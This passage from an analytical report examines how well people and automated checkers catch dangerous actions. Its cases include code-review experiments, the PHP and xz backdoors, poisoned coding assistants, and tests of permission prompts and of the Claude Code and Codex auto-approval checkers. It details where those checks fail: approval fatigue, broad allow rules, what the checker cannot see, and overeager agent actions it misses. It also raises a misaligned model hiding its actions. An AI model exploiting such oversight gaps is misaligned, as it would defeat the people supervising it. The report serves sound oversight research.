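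Neither experiment measured false alarms, so the instruction could have made reviewers more suspicious as well as more attentive. If reviewers without the instruction would wrongly flag 5% of sound password code, the instruction would have to raise that rate to about 29% for suspicion alone to lift detection from 21% to 61%. That rise is so large that suspicion seems unlikely to explain the whole gain, but a smaller rise could explain part of it.

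### Flaws in the last file

How much attention a flaw gets also depends on its position in the change. Most review tools list the changed files alphabetically, and reviewers tend to start at the top. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people to review a change of five short files, with one bug in the first file and an unrelated bug in the last. The researchers swapped those two files for about half the participants.

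One bug denied level 2 members a discount. Members at levels 2 to 4 should have received 10% off, but the code tested for levels above 2. When this bug was in the first file, 34 of 56 people (61%) found it, compared with 18 of 50 (36%) when it was in the last. The other bug was a missing instruction in a calculation of shipping costs. It was found by 52% of people when it was in the first file and 43% when it was in the last, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

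The paper reports that the odds of detecting the discount bug were 64% lower. *Breaking the Alphabet* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) describes developers as "64% less likely" to detect it, but the probability fell by about 41%. Its survey of 1,355 developers found that 64% worried that the default order might make them miss bugs. But in the earlier experiment, nearly three quarters of the participants thought that a bug's position had made no difference to whether they found it. Perhaps developers accept that attention lapses in general but doubt that their own lapsed in the review they had just done.

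An agent's work is often presented as a long list too, and a dangerous step can be anywhere in it. If position matters within five files of about 50 lines each, a supervisor reading a long log has reason to start, for example, with the steps that delete things or change permissions instead of at the top.

### Which reviewers caught more

In the 2021 experiment, Braz and colleagues fitted a statistical model with the type of flaw and 23 other variables. Years of professional development and years of using Java, the language of the code, did not significantly predict who found the flaw. People were more likely to find it if they reviewed code more often or actively thought about vulnerabilities when writing their own code. Each step up the scale multiplied the odds of finding the flaw by about 2.6 for reviewing code and 2.9 for thinking about vulnerabilities.

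With 23 variables and the usual 5% threshold, about one would probably look significant by luck, and the later experiments suggest it was frequent reviewing. In 2022, frequent reviewing didn't predict who found the leak into the log or who found the outdated password method. In the experiment on file position, people who had recently reviewed code more often were less likely to find the shipping bug. The benefit of thinking about vulnerabilities while coding looks more believable, because this habit again predicted who found the leak in 2022, although not who found the outdated password method. However, people who describe themselves as security-minded may also just know more about security.

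None of the three experiments found a significant effect of years of experience, but they don't rule one out. For the leak into the log, each step up a scale from no experience to more than ten years could have cut the odds of a catch by about a third or raised them by about 40%. The instruction had a much clearer effect than experience. An employer who can afford only one improvement should probably try the instruction before paying for more senior reviewers.

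### Code that an AI has already reviewed

An AI reviewer can also direct a person's attention, though not always usefully. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) had 29 developers carry out 72 reviews of small programs containing planted problems, which ranged from duplicated code to logic errors. Developers did a third of the reviews alone. They started another third from a review by GPT-4, then a leading model, and the rest from a supposedly automatic review that listed every planted problem.

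GPT-4 identified an average of 42% of the planted problems in its reviews. Developers who started from those reviews ended with a median of 50%, the same as developers working alone. They mostly kept the AI's comments and stayed near the lines it had flagged. In total, they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those working alone. Years of programming experience again made no significant difference to who found the problems.

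Marginal detection, meaning what a person catches that the other safeguards would have missed, was small here. If the AI and the person had found problems independently, together they should have caught about 71%, or 1 − (0.58 × 0.50). Some overlap is likely, but the developers caught far less than that. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after the person has submitted their own.

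This result is out of date in one respect, because current models find far more problems than GPT-4 did. Developers who started from the complete list usually reported all the planted problems by keeping what was on it. A better AI reviewer may therefore improve the outcome even if the person adds nothing, but that person would do little to catch what the AI misses.

Researchers still rely on the 2024 experiment. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (2026) cites it as showing that starting from an AI's review is counterproductive. This slightly overstates the result, because developers who started from an AI's review found as many of the planted problems as those working alone, and also found a greater number of minor problems. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026), which tests how well AI reviewers find bugs, cites the same experiment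 for the claim that automated reviews redirect attention.

Newer experiments have studied related questions without repeating that design. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as AI-written. The practitioners looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% for more complex code, but their eye movements suggested that they read it no more thoroughly. The study did not measure whether they caught more faults. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026), 125 people chose between two AI-written fixes for a vulnerability and were then told, falsely, that a human had written one of them. Some switched to the supposedly human fix, although most ignored the label. Neither experiment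 shows that telling reviewers an AI wrote the code helps them find flaws.

The evidence from people watching an agent is more encouraging. *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) studied people supervising an agent as it used websites with manipulative designs, such as hidden terms. They focused on the agent's path and noticed less of the rest of the page, but in 14 of the 16 tasks they were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising the agent. Following an AI's lead can therefore narrow what people notice and still leave them better off overall, at least when the manipulation is on the path they are watching.

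### When the supervisor is thinking about the task

Most people running an agent are like the reviewers who weren't told to look for security flaws. They want the agent to fix a bug or build a page, and they check whether it has. One interviewee in *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) said that as long as the goal is achieved, "you do not care what commands or outputs the AI is giving."

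The researchers then had 36 people complete programming tasks with an agent that sometimes introduced defects. People readily noticed that something was wrong when a defect made a check fail, but when the checks passed, they often missed the defect while feeling highly confident. A failure reminds people to look closely, but a dangerous action may not cause one. For example, an agent could use an administrator's role to set up access to billing information without any errors.

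The agent seldom reminds the supervisor either. In *SWE-chat*'s (2026) records of real use, agents such as Claude Code stopped to ask a clarifying question in only 3% of turns and rarely signalled uncertainty. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 70% of the practitioners surveyed said they paid more attention when the work was important or risky. But to do that they have to recognise the risk beforehand, and a request to clean up old branches sounds routine.

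Telling supervisors to look for danger might work less well than it did with the reviewers Braz and colleagues studied in 2022. Those reviewers had nothing else to do, while a supervisor is also trying to finish a job. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes an experiment in which 44 professional developers wrote security-related code, with and without the AI assistant GitHub Copilot. Although they knew that the researchers would evaluate security, only a few explicitly considered it when working with Copilot, and none produced a fully secure program. They may have given most of their attention to making the code work.

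The reviewers in the 2022 experiment also received their instruction once, just before a single review. A supervisor may see dozens of permission prompts in a day and could soon stop noticing a standing reminder to be careful. A separate review of the agent's planned actions, in which the supervisor checks only what each could destroy or expose, would be closer to what the experiment tested.

Supervisors will need expertise to spot some dangers, even when they are told to look for them. A command to delete a whole disk is like the SQL injection, because many people have seen warnings about it. A command that copies an empty folder over a full one is more like the negative vacation days, because it looks like ordinary work until the supervisor thinks through what it will do. A reminder can only help supervisors use knowledge they already have, so experts may gain more from it than novices.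 If so, comparing the two groups without a reminder would understate the value of expertise. Employers who test their supervisors should therefore do so both with and without a reminder.

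## Malicious code in two open-source projects

Code reviewers usually look for accidental flaws, such as a missing input check, which nobody has tried to hide. Someone supervising an AI agent may also face deliberate concealment. An attacker who plants instructions for the agent doesn't want the supervisor to notice them, and a misaligned model might hide what it is doing.

Skill at finding accidental flaws may not carry over to code written to deceive. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of one kind of flaw and 10% of another. If accidental flaws are evenly split between the two kinds, the reviewer will catch half of them. But an attacker who knows the reviewer's weakness will use only the second kind, and the reviewer will catch just 10%. However, attackers rarely know a reviewer that well, and some make little effort to hide their malicious code.

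### A false typo fix in PHP

The programming language PHP ran an estimated 80% of websites in 2021, according to Packet Storm's *Hackers Backdoor PHP After Breaching Internal Git Server*. Just before 6 a.m. in central Europe on Sunday 28 March that year, someone changed PHP's source code under the name of Rasmus Lerdorf, the language's creator. They described the change as a typo fix, but it would have let outsiders run their own code on any website that used the altered version.

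WeLiveSecurity (2021) credits three contributors, Markus Staab, Michael Voříšek and Jake Birchall, with noticing the change. Voříšek asked what the suspicious line did, and Birchall explained it. The Record's *Hackers backdoor PHP source code after internal repo hack* (2021) names only Voříšek as the first to spot it. Voříšek may have already guessed the answer, but having someone to ask helped. A supervisor puzzled by a permission prompt often has only the agent to ask.

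According to the timestamps in PHP.Watch's *Update to recent git.php.net incident* (2021), the maintainer Nikita Popov removed the change about 5 hours and 20 minutes after it arrived. DevStyler quotes Popov as saying that a routine review found it sooner, "a couple of hours after it was made". The difference had no practical effect, because the change was in a version that PHP would not release until the end of the year.

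Popov also revoked Lerdorf's access, assuming someone had taken over the account. But the attacker could also log in as Popov, according to server logs on PHP.Watch. About seven hours after the first removal, the attacker restored the malicious code under Popov's name. Another contributor, Levi Morrison, removed it within 1 hour and 40 minutes. The contributors were probably faster because they already knew about the attack, but the second change also arrived in the early evening instead of at dawn.

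Catching this attack took little security expertise. The code was in plain view and called a function that runs text as a program, which PHP.Watch thought would alarm anyone monitoring the changes. HD Moore, co-founder of the network company Rumble, suspected the attackers were more interested in bragging about getting in than in breaking into websites. The incident shows that people who read changes can catch a blatant attack, but it is weak evidence about attacks that somebody has tried to hide.

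In replies to Nikita Popov's announcement (2021), PHP contributors discussed how to prevent a repeat. One proposed that every change be reviewed before the project accepted it. Another considered this excessive for trivial work, such as fixing a typo in a comment, even though the malicious change was also described as a typo fix.

### A backdoor in xz

xz is a widely used program and library for compressing files. On some Linux systems, the program that handles remote logins also loads this library, so a backdoor in xz could let an attacker run commands without logging in.

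*Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024) traces the attack to October 2021, when someone calling themselves Jia Tan sent the project a harmless improvement. Jia Tan then did useful work for more than two years. The maintainer, Lasse Collin, ran xz as an unpaid hobby. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that he was slow and pressed him to hand over control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly. The first release with the backdoor came out on 24 February 2024.

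The attacker disguised part of the backdoor as test data and put another part only in the release files, so the project's public code history never contained all of it. Richard Jones of Red Hat, who had dealt with Jia Tan over an update for the Fedora version of Linux, wrote on the Fedora mailing list (2024) that even days of inspecting the release would very probably not have revealed the problem. People who accepted a backdoor have a reason to believe nobody could have found it. But Thomas Roccia, a Microsoft security researcher who studied the attack afterwards, also thought most malware researchers would have missed it (The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast, *Behind the Scenes of the XZ vuln*, 2024).

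The backdoor caused a tool that checks programs for memory errors to report faults in xz. Fedora's developers told Jia Tan about the faults and switched off the feature that seemed responsible in both Fedora versions that had the new xz. This disabled the backdoor before they knew it existed. Jia Tan then released a new version that stopped the reports, and when the developers installed it, they switched the feature back on in one of the two Fedora versions.

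Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the PostgreSQL database, saw a similar warning in late February. He didn't have time to investigate it, so he suppressed it. A month later, he was measuring small differences in the database's speed, which required an otherwise idle machine. He noticed the login program using a surprising amount of processing power, even though login attempts from the internet failed immediately. He traced the activity to the xz library, where his tools couldn't match the running code to any named function, and then remembered the earlier warning.

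Freund was already suspicious when he found that the backdoor slowed logins, although in the popular version of the story the slow logins are what he noticed first. In his comment on *A backdoor in xz* (2024), he wrote that he hadn't noticed anything while logging in. His public warning, *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024), shows the time for a failed login rising from 0.3 to 0.8 seconds. He used this delay as a quick way to tell whether the backdoor was active.

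Freund reported the backdoor privately on 28 March, 33 days after the first release that contained it. By then, it had reached test versions of Debian and Fedora. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that it also reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, a version of Linux that receives new software continuously.

Freund wrote in his warning that he was not a security researcher. He had worked on operating systems, libraries and databases, so he knew what an idle machine should look like and how to investigate one that looked wrong. A novice would probably have given up much earlier, if they had noticed anything at all. Of the two incidents, this one is better evidence that expertise helps, but Freund noted that "with the same set of skills, I didn't find it the first time". In February he had the knowledge but not the time, and he doubted that he would have succeeded in March if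 he hadn't remembered the earlier warning.

### Why one attack lasted hours and the other weeks

The most obvious difference is that anyone who read the changes to PHP could see the whole attack, whereas someone could have read and understood every change in xz's public history without seeing the complete backdoor. People could see the backdoor's side effects, but investigating odd behaviour takes different skills from reading code.

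Both attackers also exploited trust. The PHP attacker submitted code under two trusted names, but contributors questioned it anyway. Some of them wanted to require cryptographic signatures, which show who submitted a change and would have made the impersonation harder. Signatures would not have stopped the attack on xz, because Jia Tan created and signed the affected releases (Collin, *xz backdoor*, 2024).

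The trust Jia Tan had earned brought control of the releases and shared access to the project's address for bug reports. When Fedora's developers noticed a symptom of the malicious code, they reported it to Jia Tan, who had caused it, and accepted the fix. A supervisor who asks an agent to explain its own suspicious command is in a similar position.

Jia Tan was very insistent that Fedora update, which may look suspicious in hindsight. Jones (2024), replying to a similar suggestion, said that keen maintainers are normally welcome and that he had sent such messages himself. Suppose one maintainer in 10,000 is malicious, and that 90% of malicious maintainers press for updates, compared with 5% of honest ones. Then only about 1 in 560 of those who press for updates is malicious. Treating them all as suspects would raise hundreds of false alarms for each real attacker, so a volunteer project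 would soon stop doing it. Checking the release files of every widely used project would at least not depend on guessing who is honest.

More people were probably reading the changes to PHP, too. At least three contributors examined the first change within hours. Only two people are known to have had the power to change xz, and one was the attacker. A participant in the Fedora discussion thought the other did not seem to be reviewing the changes, although an outsider could not have been certain.

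Extra reviewers would have helped little in xz because the malicious code was so well hidden. Even if 100 people each had a one in a thousand chance of noticing it, there would have been only about a 10% chance that any of them did. Adding reviewers might therefore have achieved less than checking that the release files matched the public code.

Luck played a much larger part in the discovery of the xz backdoor. Freund wrote that it "really required a lot of coincidences". He needed an idle machine and a reason to care about tiny differences in speed, and the backdoor had to be slow enough to show up. He also thought the attacker may have been in a hurry. Other developers, who did not know about the attack, were working to stop the login program from loading xz as a general precaution, and this would have defeated the backdoor. Without that pressure, the attacker might have waited until the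 backdoor was faster, and Freund would not have noticed it.

Because of these differences, we can't tell how much of the gap between 5 hours and 33 days came from better concealment and how much came from trust. We also can't calculate a detection rate from two discoveries. Freund said people had caught a few other attempts over the years, but nobody can count the ones they missed. There is no record of false alarms either. Engineers presumably often investigate odd processor use and find an ordinary bug, and those cases don't make the news.

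### Insecure suggestions and malicious packages

Experiments can provide the missing denominator, because the researchers know where the bad code is. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands*, studied what happens when an attacker tampers with a coding assistant so that it suggests insecure code. They gave 30 professional developers, 12 of them security experts, three short programming tasks, such as encrypting social security numbers and looking up records in a database. Some of the developers had a tampered assistant and were not told about it.

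Developers whose assistant wrote code on request accepted the tampered code 70% to 90% of the time. They produced vulnerable code in 70% to 100% of tasks, compared with 30% to 80% for those whose assistant only completed lines they had started. These ranges combine the security experts with everyone else. Developers with no assistant were also less likely to write insecure code than those whose assistant wrote code on request, so a lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation. Many developers probably copied code they could have recognised as unsafe if they had examined it.

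The tampered suggestions contained familiar faults, including SQL injection and an encryption key written directly into the code. An assistant can make the same mistakes without being tampered with. Oh and colleagues cite an earlier test in which about 40% of 1,689 programs generated with GitHub Copilot were vulnerable. When a malicious flaw looks just like an accidental one, a supervisor who knows enough to catch the accidental flaw can catch the malicious one too, without working out whether anyone intended it. The xz backdoor was different because the attacker had also hidden the code from the people who might have recognised it.

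In another experiment from that period, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2022) found in *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* that people with an AI assistant wrote significantly less secure code than people without one and were more likely to believe that their code was secure. Both experiments predate current agents, and the rates may be very different now. But a supervisor who feels sure that the code is safe has little reason to check it, however good the agent is.

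Malicious packages pose a harder problem. A package is a bundle of code that programmers download and build into their own software, and npm is the main registry for JavaScript packages. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), which tests automated tools, not people, points out that malicious and harmless packages call the same functions. A package that contacts a server might be checking for updates or sending out stolen passwords. A reviewer with technical knowledge can tell what the code can do, but must also judge whether a package of that kind has a legitimate reason to do it.

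Developers don't seem eager to make that judgement by reading code. *Understanding npm Developers' Practices, Challenges, and Recommendations for Secure Package Development* (2026) surveyed 75 npm package developers, who worried about malicious code but preferred automated methods to code review. That preference is reasonable if reading code is slow and unreliable, but the survey did not measure how much malicious code the respondents would catch with either method.

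Oh and colleagues surveyed 238 people online, about 90% of them students, to measure how well they recognise insecure code. They showed each person two pieces of code and asked which lines were vulnerable, so participants knew there was something to find. Even so, only 41% found a flaw in the handling of security keys, 18% found a flaw in the encryption, and 8% found both.

Twenty people found both flaws, close to the 18 we would expect if finding one had nothing to do with finding the other. An employer who tested these people on one flaw would have learned almost nothing about whether they would find the other. Two flaws are too few to rule out a general ability to spot flaws, and such an ability might show more clearly in a group with more professionals.

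Self-reported security experience correlated only weakly with quiz score (0.18), accounting for about 3% of the variation in how people ranked. People who reported security experience were also more willing to trust AI-written code, perhaps because they expected to catch any problems themselves. An employer who chose supervisors from this group by their stated security experience would have gained very little skill and might have picked people who checked the AI's code less.

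## A test of 1,053 people on permission prompts

In August 2026, Anthropic published an experiment on how often people block a dangerous command when an agent asks permission to run it. The company hired 1,053 paid professional testers through a research vendor for what it described as a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text changed, so the dangerous command could not run.

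Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) blocked the command. The margin of error should be about two percentage points. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, the automatic checker that approves or blocks Claude Code's actions in the user's place. It blocked 937 of them (89%).

People say they are more careful than this. *Let the Agent Do It?* reports a survey in which 48% of practitioners said they read permission requests carefully, and 77% said they take extra care over requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. These practitioners were not Anthropic's testers and were supervising their own work, but the gap is wide enough that self-reports are a poor substitute for a test.

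### What people added to the checker

Anthropic reports that the checker blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers blocked only 6 that the checker allowed. These counts and the totals determine the rest of the table.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

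An employer who already has the checker needs to know how many of the checker's misses the testers caught. They caught 6 of 116, or 5.2%. If either the tester or the checker could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands, raising detection from 89.0% to 89.6%. That is one extra catch for every 176 sessions, all of which contained a dangerous command. Extra catches would presumably be rarer in ordinary work, where most sessions contain none.

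The testers did worse on the commands the checker missed than on the others. If their errors had been independent of the checker's, they would have blocked about 16 of those 116 commands (116 × 0.136). If the 1,053 trials were independent, a shortfall this large would occur by chance less than once in a hundred experiments. The testers and the checker probably both missed some commands because those commands looked harmless.

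Anthropic does not say how many different commands it used, which affects how far the table can be trusted. If it used ten equally often, about 105 testers would have seen each one, and a single command that always got past the checker could account for nearly all of the checker's misses. The 5.2% would then mostly reflect how people respond to that one command.

The combined figure of 89.6% also assumes that a person can only block additional actions. But when auto mode blocks an action, Claude may look for a safer route or ask the user, who can approve it. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, tested a similar arrangement. A model approved some of an agent's everyday actions and referred the rest to the user, including all seven that went beyond the assigned task. The 44 people in this group approved those seven actions 46%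 of the time, so the model and the people together stopped only 54%. Some of the actions were mild, such as adding $12 of travel insurance, so people may have been happy to allow them. Still, a checker's detection rate overstates the protection it gives if a tired supervisor can approve whatever it flags.

### Approval fatigue

The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The checker's rate stayed the same throughout. This decline is known as approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many harmless requests stop looking closely at new ones. But Anthropic does not report whether it chose the moment of the dangerous prompt at random. If it did not, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have been the ones who had clicked quickly from the start.

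Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result. If everyone had done as well as the testers who saw the command early, about 179 people would have blocked it instead of 143, and about 870 would still have approved it. The testers may have brought the habit of approving prompts from other work.

The 97% approval rate for Claude Code's permission prompts is up from the 93% that Anthropic reported in March 2026, so the rejection rate has more than halved. Users may have become less careful, or agents may be proposing fewer objectionable actions. A third of the practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* admitted that they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that constant clicking cancels out the time the agent saves.

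Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Claude presents far fewer plans than prompts, and it presents them before the work starts, usually in plain language. The user also knows what the result should be, so judging a plan may take less technical knowledge than judging a command. This makes plans a promising place for supervisors to focus their attention. But a sensible plan to tidy up a project may not include the command that later deletes the wrong folder.

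Expertise can't help a supervisor catch a dangerous action at a permission prompt that never appears, and many users have stopped seeing most prompts. According to Anthropic, as of June 2026 about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of these rules were broad. Some allowed any command, and most of the others allowed anything run through a language such as Python, which is nearly as permissive. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

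*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. The reports do not show how often people switch off approvals without harm, so we can't use them to estimate how much doing so raises the risk.

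### Why people blocked more in other experiments

Two other experiments in 2026 found much higher detection rates than Anthropic did. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny an agent's requests, half of which were unsafe. Some of the unsafe requests looked fine on their own. In one scenario, the user had told the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. The agent copied raw invoice rows into a file, then asked to send that file to the auditor, who was an approved recipient.

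One group saw a conventional prompt with a short description of the action. Another saw a prompt with a quotation of the user's original restriction and the consequence, which was that the agent would now send an attachment that came from raw invoice rows. In Yan's experiment, a group of 34 people had to approve each of an agent's 18 actions over a simulated day of email and travel. Nobody in the experiment worked in the software industry.

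The table compares the results. Skill is d′, calculated here from the pooled rates.

| Group | Share of requests that were unsafe or unwanted | Blocked | Harmless or required actions approved | Skill (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers | One planted command per session | 13.6% | Not reported | Unknown |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | Half | 45.0% | 91.7% | 1.3 |
| Hossain and colleagues, prompt stating the consequence | Half | 75.8% | 85.8% | 1.8 |
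| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 94.1% | 1.8 |

Anthropic did not report how often its testers rejected harmless prompts. If they rejected 3%, as users do in everyday work, their d′ would be about 0.8. To match the checker's 89% catch rate with that skill, they would have to reject about two thirds of harmless prompts. So the checker's advantage is probably much more than a greater readiness to block, although this estimate combines figures from two groups of people.

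Yan's participants had an easier task than Anthropic's professional testers, so the results don't show that people without software backgrounds supervise agents better. Yan's participants had to recognise that nobody had asked the agent to read private messages, which takes no technical knowledge. They only had to approve or deny actions, which were described in plain language. Unwanted actions were also common, and people tend to miss rare targets more often. Anthropic's testers had a coding task to finish, and each saw a single dangerous command among dozens of ordinary ones, which is closer to real supervision.

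Their situation was less realistic in that they were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if the agent deleted everything. A tester who assumed the environment was disposable might have approved a destructive command on purpose. Knowing they were being evaluated should have made the testers more careful, but probably not as careful as people whose own data is at risk. The rate for developers working on their own code could therefore be well above 13.6%, but Anthropic's experiment can't show by how much.

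Prompts that state the consequence of a request seem to help people tell unsafe requests from harmless ones. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw the consequence blocked many more unsafe requests and rejected only slightly more harmless ones. Most of the improvement came from having more information. A third group saw the same facts in an ordinary chronological log and blocked 67.5% of unsafe requests, and the difference between this group and the one that saw the consequence could be due to chance.

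The extra information takes time to read. The median decision took 16 seconds with the conventional prompt and 33 seconds with the statement of consequences. A supervisor who answered 200 prompts a day at the slower pace would spend nearly two hours on them. Prompts like these are probably practical only if something else already handles the routine actions.

Reducing the number of prompts did not make people stricter in Yan's experiment. A third group of 35 people first set their own rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data, choosing whether to allow such actions, forbid them or be asked each time. They chose to be asked in 81% of cases, and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that the agent asked about. They saw 11 prompts on average instead of 18, yet they blocked only 40% of the unwanted actions, compared with about 60% for people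 who had to approve everything. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel they had already dealt with the danger.

### Would experienced developers have done better?

Anthropic's post does not break the results down by experience, job or skill. It is also unclear how many of the testers were developers, because the post calls them "paid professional testers", while the caption of an Anthropic chart, reproduced in *Simon Willison's Weblog* (2026), calls them "paid developers".

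Given the overall catch rate, experienced developers could have done very well only if they were a small share of the testers. If half the testers were experienced and nobody else blocked a command, the experienced half would have caught only 27%. If a fifth were experienced, their rate could have been as high as 68%.

The experiment also cannot show whether some individuals were reliably good at blocking dangerous commands, because each tester saw only one planted command. If every tester had a 13.6% chance of blocking it, the expected total would be 143. The total would be the same if 143 testers always blocked such commands and the other 910 never did. An employer could find excellent supervisors by testing people only in the second case. Telling the two cases apart requires several planted commands per person.

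Even a breakdown by experience would not explain why people approved the command. Some may not have understood it, and others may not have read it. Braz and colleagues separated these explanations by telling some code reviewers to look for security flaws, but Anthropic's experiment had no comparable group.

*Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) did compare experts with other people, though on a different task. In the study, 303 people worked with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. One agent, for example, recommended a malicious software package, and another leaked private information in an email. Afterwards, the researchers asked participants whether anything had seemed unusual. Among those who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, people with advanced technical expertise noticed something 6.8% of the time, compared with 9.6% for the others.

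Li and colleagues call this an "Expert's Paradox", and suggest that experts concentrate on the quality of the agent's work and forget to question how the agent produced it. A gap of three points between groups of 69 and 114 people could easily be due to chance, so the paradox may not exist. But the experts did no better in the other two conditions either. Expertise made far less difference than an alert that interrupted people when the agent's output was suspicious. Overall, 25% of people noticed with the alert, compared with 8.6% with the disclaimer.

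Professionals also defer to agents within their own field. In the trial described in Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts carried out a statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour particular options. The analysts followed its preference 86% of the time. The questions had more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent was not necessarily an error, and an analyst who accepts a debatable method might still refuse to delete a database. But the trial is a reason to doubt that professional knowledge alone makes people independent of the agent they supervise.

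### How the checker works and what it misses

According to Anthropic, auto mode lets an action go ahead unchecked if it only reads or searches files, or if it matches the user's own narrow rules. Edits to files inside the project also go unchecked, because the user can review them later and undo them with version control. The checker examines everything else, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

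The checker is a language model that works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. If the first stage flags an action, the second reasons about the same information before deciding. Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of the files and web pages it has read. The agent therefore can't persuade the checker to approve an action, and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a web page don't reach the checker directly. But the checker sometimes lacks relevant facts. If an agent tries to cancel a particular job on a shared cluster, the checker can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's name or made it up.

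In March 2026, Anthropic tested this system on 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removed about 95% of the false alarms, but it also let through roughly ten more of every hundred dangerous actions. Anthropic evidently accepted this because frequent interruptions would lead people to switch off the checks again.

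With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could be between about 9% and 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so they don't include actions that nobody noticed. The checker might miss more of those.

The checker's miss rate in the August experiment was lower, at 11%, but this doesn't prove that it had improved. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, whereas the March cases were usually hard because the checker had to decide whether something the user had said amounted to permission. Better evidence of improvement comes from Anthropic's work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the checker, its miss rate on those attacks, some of which Anthropic had never seen, fell from 12% to 7%.

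*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the first independent test of auto mode. The test used 128 ambiguous prompts, in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Yan cites it as evidence that automated permission systems miss some actions that exceed what the user allowed.

Counts of blocked actions in real use are also hard to interpret. Vorwerck (2026) reports in *Running auto mode in production* that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at Gusto, a software company, included at least one block, and takes this as evidence that the checker is "doing real work". But false alarms alone could produce that rate. If the checker wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, a session with 26 actions has about a 10% chance of at least one false block (1 − 0.996²⁶). To know whether the blocks at Gusto were useful, someone would have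 to review the blocked actions.

### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual approval with auto mode in actual use. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and assessed how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A grade of 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a business's live database. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm graded 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

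This evidence avoids the main weakness of the experiment, because these people had their own work at stake. But the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions, so the difference between modes could come from which sessions were flagged. Suppose people ran the same number of sessions in each mode, and ten in each caused serious harm. If the safety systems flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 automatic ones, the shares would be 6.3% and 2.4%, even though the two modes were equally safe. The systems could flag more automatic sessions if they also flagged attempts that the checker had stopped.

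Users also chose their own mode, and some switch to manual approval for their riskiest work. Vorwerck describes a Gusto engineer, Chad Kunsman, who does this when a session touches production infrastructure, then verifies each action by hand. If many people do the same, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes are serious. On the other hand, Claude works about nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode, so if auto sessions are also longer overall, it has more chances to cause harm in them. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to share their data, and Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. The result is consistent with the experiment but too weak to confirm it.

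### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar checker for Codex in April 2026. In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) give reasons much like Anthropic's: users grow tired of prompts and switch them off, write rules that allow almost anything, or approve commands they don't understand "due to lack of expertise, reviewer fatigue, or both". The post does not measure how much each of these contributes.

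Codex normally works inside a sandbox and needs approval only to do something outside it. With Auto-review, a separate agent gives or denies that approval. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions inside OpenAI, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox. Auto-review examined the other 720 and denied 7. Codex found a safer way to continue after 4 of the denials and stopped to ask the user after the other 3, so people faced 3 interruptions instead of 720.

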